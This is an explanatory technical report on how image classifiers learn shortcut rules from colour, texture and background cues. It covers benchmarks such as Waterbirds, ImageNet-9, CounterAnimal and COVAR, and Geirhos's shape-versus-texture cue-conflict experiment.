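# Colour, texture and background shortcuts in image classifiers, and how concept probes expose them

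## What a shortcut is and when it fails

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers match most of the labels. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so the program can do well on them by detecting grass rather than cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that report a herd of grazing sheep in a picture of an empty green hillside.

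A shortcut is a rule of this kind, which works on the data used in development but relies on a cue that does not define the class. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, a statistical link in a dataset that need not hold elsewhere. Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use. The first covers rules whose accuracy disappears when the data change, the second covers rules based on a non-causal link to the label, and the third covers rules that are brittle under tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image. A rule can meet one definition without meeting the others. For example, a rule that identifies cats by their fur fails on a hairless cat, even though fur is part of most cats, whereas grass is only part of a cow's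 surroundings.

Researchers look for shortcuts with concept probes, which test whether a classifier encodes or uses a property people can name, such as "red" or "grass". Most probes act on the internal parts of a trained classifier, so this report describes those parts first.

### From image to label

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. The classifier passes the grid through a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its input and applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for an image. The last layer turns the previous layer's activation $h$ into one score per class, the logit $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where the weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ come from training. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities,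 $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier assigns the class with the highest logit as the label. The layers up to $h$ are called the encoder.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each output number measures how strongly the pixels under the filter match its pattern. Since the same filter applies everywhere, a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Each response in an early layer depends only on neighbouring pixels, and deeper layers combine these responses over larger areas. This design makes rules about an object's position hard to learn, but it doesn't determine whether the network will classify objects by their outline, surface or surroundings. Many of the experiments on shortcuts use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

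The vision transformer drops most of these built-in assumptions. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes its position. Self-attention layers then mix information between all patches, however far apart they are, and an extra vector that passes through the same layers supplies the final activation. The network has to learn the spatial relations between patches from data. When trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets, but with 14 million to 300 million training images it matched or beat them. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) treats every pixel as its own patch,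 with good results, which suggests that a vision network doesn't need a built-in focus on neighbouring pixels.

### Cues and core features

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reserves the word "cue" for properties of the pictured object and "feature" for what a network learns. It defines an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, which include more than the silhouette. Texture is an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, such as skin, fur or a picture packed with bottles, but not a single bottle. Colour is the hue and brightness of the pixels, whatever their arrangement. Background is everything outside the object.

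A core feature is a property that defines the class, so which cue is core depends on the task. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Colour is the core feature there, and gender is the spurious cue, because most of the blond people in the collection are women. Texture can also be a core feature, as it is in tissue scans and textile samples. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found that networks trained on such images relied mostly on slow variations in brightness across the picture, such as shading and camera effects, although the fine detail predicted the class better.

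Li and colleagues define shortcuts formally for problems with two classes. A core feature takes the same value on two images exactly when the images share a label. To compare two features, they take pairs of images on which the features conflict, such as two digits of the same class in different colours. They then measure how often the classifier gives different labels to images of the same class, or the same label to images of different classes. They prove that, where a core feature exists, every classifier that gets some images right and some wrong has at least one shortcut by this definition. That shortcut can be the classifier's own output, so the theorem alone is little cause for concern, and a useful diagnosis has to identify something in the image.

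### Why training finds shortcuts

Training lowers a number called the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the average over the $n$ training images of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i).$$

The loss formula contains images, labels and probabilities but no term for the cue that produced a probability, so grass lowers the loss as well as horns do if it accompanies the label as reliably. Once a classifier predicts the label well from one cue, training does little to teach it another. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that class. If an image's background already yields a probability of 0.99, the slope is only −0.01, and the image hardly changes the weights that might have learned shape.

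Which cue a network comes to rely on depends a good deal on how easily the network can extract it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and tested how well a linear readout could recover each property from a network's upper layers. Before any training, colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on labels that two of the properties predicted perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured property sometimes became harder to recover than it had been before training. This order is specific to these artificial images, and networks trained on ordinary photographs often favour texture over shape. The more general finding is that networks tend to rely on the properties that were easier to recover before training.

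A network can even rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable hard one. In a second experiment, with strings of ones and zeros instead of images, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network a hard cue that matched the label 90% of the time and an easy cue whose reliability they varied. When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the cue points to the correct label, $\rho = \Pr(y = \mathrm{sign}(z))$ for a cue with value $z$ and labels of +1 and −1. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue. The team drew a circle and a square on each image, made the colour of each shape a cue to the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. When the two cues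 were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and this bias grew with the shape's size. With the availability ratio fixed at four, the network relied more on the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, which may partly explain why networks rely on them. The team also trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds in front of matching or mismatched scenery. Accuracy on the mismatched images rose when the team shrank the background or removed its colour.

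Networks learn shortcuts partly because they fit some patterns faster than others. The neural tangent kernel is an approximation that treats the training of a very wide network as a linear problem. Under a squared-error loss, the remaining error splits into separate directions, and the error along direction $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the training time and $\lambda_i$ is a number set by the data and the network. A larger $\lambda_i$ means faster learning. Lim and colleagues showed that, for linear networks and clustered data, larger clusters have larger $\lambda_i$. If 95% of the water birds appear over water, those images form a large cluster, and the network learns the background before the bird.

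They also found that such directions keep more weight after training has finished. This seems to conflict with a proof by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no bias towards available cues, while ReLU networks do. But Hermann's team varied the strength of a cue, while Lim's varied the size of a cluster, and the earlier proof assumed that images within a class differ very little. Lim and colleagues dropped that assumption, and in their analysis cluster size matters at the end of training because of the spread within clusters. It is not known how far either theory applies to large networks. Measurements on a pretrained ResNet-18 were consistent with Lim and colleagues' finding, but the team had picked the "shortcut labels" by hand after looking at the network's test predictions.

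A network's reliance on a shortcut can also change during training. On coloured digits, Li and colleagues found that the network learned colour almost immediately and the digit only later, but then came to rely mainly on the digit. Random noise in the images made the network rely more on colour, while smaller training batches reduced that reliance.

Easy cues also take up a larger share of a network's activations than hard ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes this to networks learning hard cues later and having more ways to represent them. A cue can therefore be prominent in the activations without deciding the label.

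### What a held-out test can show

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data and test the finished classifier on it. The score estimates how often the classifier is right on images from the same source. For two rules $f$ and $g$, the true accuracies on that source can differ by no more than the probability that the rules disagree:

$$|\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}(g)| \le P(f(x) \ne g(x)).$$

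If shape and background always indicate the same class, the right-hand side is zero, and adding test images from that source will never distinguish the two rules.

In their 2020 article, Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate a shortcut with images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A small fully connected network, with no convolutional filters, did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the classes. A rule based on shape would have scored as well on the first set of new images, and so would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

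Shortcuts in real datasets usually have exceptions. If the background matches the label in 95% of the images, a rule based only on the background scores 95% on the held-out set, which looks like success. The rule fails on the other 5%, but the average hides this pattern, and no one would sort the test images by background without already suspecting it.

A shortcut can also lower accuracy on images from the original source. Şirin and colleagues removed gradual brightness variations from the training and test images and retrained their networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on the usual kind of test set and by up to 40% under artificial fog. The loss could be detected only by comparing the original score with that of a network trained on altered images.

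### Two kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label and $c$ for the value of a cue in the image, such as grass or sand. "Dev" marks the data used in development and "use" the images that the classifier meets afterwards. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone:

$$P_{\text{dev}}(x) \ne P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{dev}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x).$$

Correlation shift is a change in how often the cue accompanies a label:

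$$P_{\text{dev}}(c \mid y) \ne P_{\text{use}}(c \mid y).$$

The inputs and the correlation between cue and label can change together or separately. If a farm's camera moves from noon to dusk and its cows stay on grass, only the inputs change, and a rule based on grass still works as long as it can detect grass in poor light. If the cows move to a beach, the correlation breaks. The accuracy of a rule that uses only the cue equals the cue's predictivity, so any drop in predictivity lowers accuracy by the same amount.

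Whether correlation shift leaves $P(y \mid x)$ alone depends on how clearly the image shows the core feature. A legible 5 is a 5 in any colour, and changing the colours is then a covariate shift too. Blurred animals are different. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that the visible outline suggests the right animal 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time, and that the two err independently. Take an image with a camel-like outline on grass. In the development data the probability that it shows a camel is

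$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32,$$

so "cow" is the better answer. If the background later carries no information, the probability becomes 0.9. The image is the same and the right bet has reversed. Some reliance on a spurious cue can thus be statistically correct at the time of training, which is why Hermann and colleagues count as bias only the reliance beyond that of the best possible classifier.

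The literature uses "covariate shift" more loosely. *Caption-Driven Explainability* (Koller, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any gap between development data and real-world data. Its example, a classifier trained on red 5s and green 8s that is later given digits in random colours, also fits the strict definition. But a green 5 has probability zero in the development data, so those data contain no evidence about how to label it.

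### Comparing an image with a text

A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a prediction. For this classifier, it would mark the digit, but it cannot show whether the classifier used the digit's colour or its shape, since both occupy the same pixels.

Words can draw that distinction, given some way to measure how well a phrase fits an image. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, supplies one. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and both vectors have the same number of entries, so they lie in one space. Cosine similarity compares an image vector $I$ with a text vector $T$:

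$$\cos(I, T) = \frac{I \cdot T}{\lVert I \rVert \, \lVert T \rVert}.$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect the value.

CLIP trains on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. It computes the similarity of every image with every caption in the batch, which gives an $N \times N$ table with the true pairs on its diagonal. The loss treats each row as a classification problem (which caption belongs to this image?) and each column as another (which image belongs to this caption?), and averages the two cross-entropies. Lowering the loss makes the true pairs more similar and the other $N^2 - N$ combinations less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion wrong combinations per batch.

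Once trained, CLIP can classify images without further examples. It encodes the name or a short description of each class and picks the text whose encoding is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million images that network was trained on. The same comparison works for phrases such as "a red digit" or "a forest". A phrase can also supply a concept direction, a line in activation space that represents a named property.

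Training only requires an image's true caption to score higher than the others in its batch, so a single similarity score means little without the score of another text for comparison. The captions also describe whole pictures, so if photographs with "cow" in the caption mostly show grass, the loss does not keep grass out of the vector for "cow".

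## Planted colour and background cues

Nobody knows for certain which cues a classifier has learned from an ordinary dataset, so there is no way to check whether a probe is right when it detects reliance on grass. Researchers avoid this problem by adding spurious cues, called planted shortcuts, to the training data. They then test the classifier on images where the cue is uninformative or is associated with the wrong class.

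### Coloured digits

The simplest planted cue is a colour added to handwritten digits. Koller and colleagues took 5s and 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale digits, and coloured the 5s red and the 8s green in the training, validation and test sets. A classifier that uses only colour therefore scores 100% on all the data the developers have, but about 50% once the colours are random. The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on these digits, and its learning curves showed no sign of a problem. They then tested a caption-based probe on the dataset, and after it pointed to colour, they converted the images to greyscale and retrained the network.

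In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used all ten digits and made colour a better cue than the digit in training, though not a perfect one. They put digits 0 to 4 in class 0 and digits 5 to 9 in class 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured the images, with red standing for class 1 and green for class 0. Colour agrees with the final labels 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

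The label noise decides whether such a change of colours is a covariate shift. Let $r$ be the probability that the digit points to the correct label and $a$ the probability that the colour does. The two classes are about equally common, and the two cues err independently. For an image whose digit points to class 1 and whose colour points to class 0,

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{r(1-a)}{r(1-a) + (1-r)a}.$$

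The red and green digits of Koller and colleagues have no label noise, so $r = 1$ and the fraction equals 1 for every $a$ below 1. Random colours therefore change only $P(x)$. With 25% noise, $r = 0.75$ and $a$ no longer drops out. In the training set with 90% agreement the probability is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.075}{0.300} = 0.25,$$

and at test it is

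$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.675}{0.700} \approx 0.96.$$

The same formula, with $a$ and $1-a$ exchanged, covers images on which both cues point to class 1:

| Image | 90% training set | 80% training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 7 (digit points to 1, colour to 0) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Red 7 (both point to 1) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Each entry is the probability that the label is 1. For a green 7, class 0 is the more likely label in both training sets but the less likely one at test, so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed and this is not a covariate shift. $P(x)$ also changes, since digit and colour disagree on 30% of the images in the first training set and 70% of the test images.

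As with the blurred cows and camels, the spurious cue predicts the training labels better than the real one does. If the two training sets are equally large, colour alone is right 85% of the time across them, and no rule can be expected to do better on new images from the same sources. Ordinary training gave 87.4% on the training sets, so the network had probably memorised some of its images. On the test set it gave 17.1%, where relying on colour alone would have given 10%. If the network gives the shared answer whenever digit and colour agree, its test accuracy is 10% plus 65% times the share of conflicting images on which it follows the digit. An accuracy of 17.1% then means that it followed the digit on about 11% of the conflicting images.

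Invariant risk minimization, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, makes use of the fact that the two training sets differ. It looks for a representation of the image on which one and the same final classifier is optimal in every training set. Colour fails this condition, because a red image should get a probability of 0.9 in one set and 0.8 in the other. The digit passes, because its reliability is 0.75 in both. The practical version minimises

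$$\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\bigl\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $R^e(\Phi)$ is the loss of the network $\Phi$ on training set $e$ and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If scaling the network's output up or down would lower the loss on one of the sets, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

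This method reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. By the calculation above, the network followed the digit on about 88% of the conflicting test images. A network given only greyscale digits did better, with 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test, close to the ceiling of 75%.

Later work found the method less dependable than this result suggests. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied it to digits with two possible colours per label and tried two ways of dividing the training data. The method never beat ordinary training, while greyscale conversion worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the cues so that colour was the stable one, and the practical version of the method failed most clearly in that setting. Greyscale conversion would delete the core feature there, so it works only for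 someone who already knows that colour is the spurious cue.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, planted a background cue instead. To make the Waterbirds dataset, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl count as water birds, and all other species count as land birds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class appears equally often on land and on water.

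Class and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

$$\min_{y,\,c} P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, c),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer, $y$ the label and $c$ the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on each group. The smallest group, water birds on land, has 56 training images, which make up 5% of the water birds, and the approximate sizes of the other groups follow from that.

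| Group | Share of training images | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | about 73% | 99.1% |
| Water bird on water | about 22% | 88.3% |
| Land bird on water | about 4% | 90.5% |
| Water bird on land | about 1% | 70.1% |

CLIP's average accuracy is about 96% when each group is weighted by its share of the training images and 87% when all groups are weighted equally. Its worst-group accuracy is 70.1%. Sagawa and colleagues report the average weighted by training share, in which a classifier could get every water bird on land wrong and lose only about one percentage point. CLIP was not trained on the planted pairing, so its difficulty with water birds in forests has another cause. Perhaps it comes from the internet photographs CLIP was trained on, or some birds may be harder to make out against leaves.

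Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds using standard training, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% in its worst group. On the training images, its accuracy was 100% in every group because it had memorised the exceptions, so comparing training accuracy across backgrounds would not have revealed its reliance on background.

The size of the failure also depends on training details that barely affect average accuracy. When the team penalised large weights much more strongly, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% and 70.7% for ordinary training. The planted cue was the same each time, so a worst-group score from one trained network is weak evidence of how the dataset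 affects networks in general.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. With default settings it raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%, because a network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss in any group. It reached 84.6% with the strong weight penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. The method needs a background label for every training image. The team also chose its settings on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, which developers who don't know about the shortcut would not have. Researchers therefore often use Waterbirds to test methods that search for unlisted shortcuts.

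Worst-group accuracy is still an average over different birds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest group, and most of the methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy. It also includes a version of Waterbirds that corrects wrong labels in the original.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

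In Waterbirds, experimenters deliberately link class to background, but most networks learn from photographs in which such links arise by themselves. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much these networks use the background by altering the test images. To build their dataset, ImageNet-9, they grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class, then separated objects from backgrounds and recombined them.

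The main measure, the background gap, is the difference in accuracy between two altered test sets. One places each object on a background from another image of the same class, and the other uses a background from an image of a random class. Both sets contain cut-out objects with imperfect edges, so the gap excludes most of the effect of the cutting and pasting itself.

The background gap is the drop in accuracy from images with same-class backgrounds to images with random ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. Measuring the drop from the original images would have given 19.9 points, most of which has nothing to do with the class of the background. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine broad classes scored 96.3%, 89.9% and 75.6%, a gap of 14.3 points. Across architectures,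 the gaps ran from 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images might explain its smaller gaps, and found no evidence for either.

They also trained networks on images in which the object's area was blacked out or covered with pieces of background. These networks classified 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class, although this experiment alone cannot show how much of it a normally trained network uses.

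For 87.5% of the objects in ImageNet-9, the team found at least one background that made the network report the background's class. That is a worst case over many backgrounds, most of which are far less effective. About 35% of the images were classified correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object was on a random background. The team concluded that the network needed the background to classify these images. Some of the errors may come from rough edges or a misleading new background, so 35% is better read as an upper estimate.

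Training on randomly recombined images reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds. Its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 points when every background came from one particular wrong class. On images with no object, its accuracy fell to 15%. It also did worse on the original photographs, where the background had been a useful clue.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that tests of this kind were designed around the mistakes of ImageNet networks and may miss the cues that CLIP has learned. Their CounterAnimal dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For each kind, it has a common group with a typical background and a counter group with a plausible but less usual one. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of the polar bears in snow and 70.91% of those on grass.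 Because the photographs are unedited, rough edges from cutting and pasting cannot explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with various designs and training data had learned these cues, which had little influence on ImageNet networks. Larger CLIP models and those trained on better data were more robust. *From What to How* (2025) reports a different ranking, using a test of how well the score for a class separates true images of that class from images that only share a spurious cue with it. On that test, CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models again did better.

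The choice of images may explain part of this disagreement. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CounterAnimal's two groups were divided by CLIP's own accuracy. If so, some drop for CLIP is built into the dataset, and networks with other weaknesses will look better on it. The drop still shows that one group is harder for CLIP, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with ImageNet networks.

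Natural photographs from CounterAnimal can also be used to plant a shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pairs similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains a classifier with all of one species in snow and all of the other on grass. Background therefore predicts species perfectly in the training data, as colour did for the red 5s and green 8s. Most of the test images swap the backgrounds.

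### Errors blamed on the background

The counter group differs from the common group in more than background. A flamingo on an unusual background may also stand in an unusual pose or be further from the camera. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background reliance cannot be the sole cause of the accuracy gaps on CounterAnimal. Agarwal and colleagues try to measure what share of the gaps it causes, using a new method, Concept Cluster Importance, and a new benchmark, COVAR.

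Concept Cluster Importance starts from the vectors that CLIP's vision transformer computes for the patches of an image. It sorts the patches into seven clusters of similar vectors, which tend to coincide with things such as an animal, the sky or a stretch of water. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time, so that the summary vector $z$ of the image can no longer draw on those patches, and records how far the similarity to a text vector $t$ falls:

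$$\Delta s_k = \cos(z, t) - \cos(\hat{z}_k, t),$$

where $\hat{z}_k$ is the summary vector with cluster $k$ blocked. The drops, scaled to add up to 1, give a map of which regions mattered. When the team deleted pixels in the order of importance given by the map, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with any of the rival methods they tried.

To sort CLIP's errors, the team drew this map for the wrong class that CLIP had chosen. A segmentation program outlined the objects, and an error counted as background-driven if the map lay mainly outside them. For errors centred on the object, the team used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do. If they did, the error counted as a fine-grained confusion.

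On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the counter group. The background accounted for 6.23% of the errors in the common group and 7.26% in the counter group, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in each group. Background errors therefore make up about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Fine-grained confusions accounted for 60.4% of the errors. If the errors were categorized correctly, CounterAnimal mostly measures how well CLIP tells similar animals apart.

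COVAR varies one factor of an image at a time. Agarwal and colleagues chose 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, submarines and cauliflowers, with 50 images each. An image editor placed each object on 20 backgrounds, from a desert to a living room, which gave 33,000 images. Each of these has 11 further variants, bringing the total to 396,000: four with the object at other scales, two from other viewpoints, two mirror images, and one each that is shifted, cropped or rotated. In a survey of 41 people, the edited images scored 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object.

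Changing only the background lowered a CLIP model's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. The drop exceeded 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, but was close to zero for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes. This seems inconsistent with the claim that the background causes few errors. The model got 47.8% of the new images wrong, and importance maps attributed 15.6% of those errors to the background, which is 7.5% of all images. Even if the model made none of these errors on the original images, they would account for less than a third of the average drop. The rest must come from flaws in the edited images or from backgrounds that influenced the answer even though the map highlighted the object.

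The second possibility is real, because a background can decide whether a classifier picks jaguar or cheetah even when most of the evidence for either lies in the animal, and the method would count that error as fine-grained confusion. The measured influence of the background also depends on the method. On misclassified Waterbirds images, the new maps placed an average of 0.164 of their weight on the background, while a rival method, TextSpan, placed 0.042 there. The main text of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking attention in every layer, but the supplement describes blocking it only in the last. If only the last layer is blocked, information from the background could already have spread to the object's patches. So the accuracy gap on CounterAnimal probably overstates the effect of the background, and the count based on importance maps probably understates it.

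The team ran COVAR on 18 models: OpenAI's CLIP, versions trained on other data, and the related SigLIP models. The best, a large model trained on a filtered dataset called DFN-5B, averaged 56.8% over the eight parts of the benchmark, and the weakest, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, averaged 36.4%. Six of the 18 show the pattern. The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels, and "background share" is the percentage of errors that the importance maps attribute to the background.

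| Model and training data | Accuracy: new background | Accuracy: new viewpoint | Accuracy: new scale | Background share: new background | Background share: new viewpoint | Background share: new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 16.8 | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 28.5 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 30.5 |
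| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 30.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 17.8 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |

Changing the viewpoint and changing the scale lower accuracy by about the same amount, but only the change of scale roughly doubles the share of errors attributed to the background. The scale variants extend the scenery around the object, so the object fills less of the picture. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks rely more on whichever cue covers more pixels. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track, but labelled it a freight car when the elephant was smaller. An unusual viewpoint seems to make the object itself harder to recognise.

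Larger models still rely on the background. At new scales, ViT-bigG has a background share of 32.7%, slightly more than the much smaller ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B. Smaller patches appear to help, as the two ViT-B models trained on DataComp-1B suggest, although these models also differ in image resolution. Agarwal and colleagues also credit carefully selected training data, such as DataComp-1B, with reducing the reliance, but their figures are mixed. At new scales, ViT-L/14 has a share of 30.2% with DataComp-1B, 35.5% with the less selective LAION-2B and 30.1% with OpenAI's training data. For ViT-B/32, the share is 38.2% with OpenAI's data and 50.7% with DataComp-1B.

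## Setting shape against texture in one image

An object and its background occupy different pixels, so experimenters can move the object to a new background. But an object's shape and texture share the same pixels, so separating them requires a different method. Geirhos and colleagues used one in a 2018 paper, and the claim that image classifiers are biased towards texture comes largely from that experiment.

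Until then, the usual explanation of a convolutional network was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and late layers combine the parts into objects. Some findings didn't fit this explanation well. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers scrambled the overall shape, and they did poorly on sketches, which keep the shape but lack the texture.

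The team first tested people and four networks on 160 photographs of objects against a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cats, bottles, clocks and trucks. Both people and networks recognised almost all of them. When the team turned the objects into black silhouettes, the networks did much worse than people, and the gap was even larger on line drawings. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they may have failed because drawings were unfamiliar. A fairer test needed images that still resembled photographs but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

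### The cue-conflict experiment

A cue-conflict image carries the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs with style transfer, a technique that uses a trained network to combine two pictures. If $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$ in one layer, the Gram matrix

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip} F_{jp}$$

measures how strongly filters $i$ and $j$ respond together. Because it sums over all positions, it describes a texture without recording where anything is. Style transfer adjusts an image's pixels until its activations resemble those of the object photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture photograph.

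The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category, such as close-ups of fur or many bottles side by side. The team used only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly when shown separately. It made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, 1,280 in total. In 80 of them, the shape and texture belong to the same class, so these don't count towards the score.

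According to the protocol, each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The study tested 97 people in nine experiments, but only ten saw the cue-conflict images with these neutral instructions.

If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

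$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large dataset, showed a similar texture bias, so the result isn't specific to ImageNet. In a control experiment, the team filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer. People still relied mostly on shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker.

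The human score may partly reflect how hard the textures were to identify. Another ten people saw the same images and were told to ignore the shape and report the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reanalysed these responses in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that only 14.2% of the answers named the right texture, against 6.25% for guessing.

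### What the ratio leaves out

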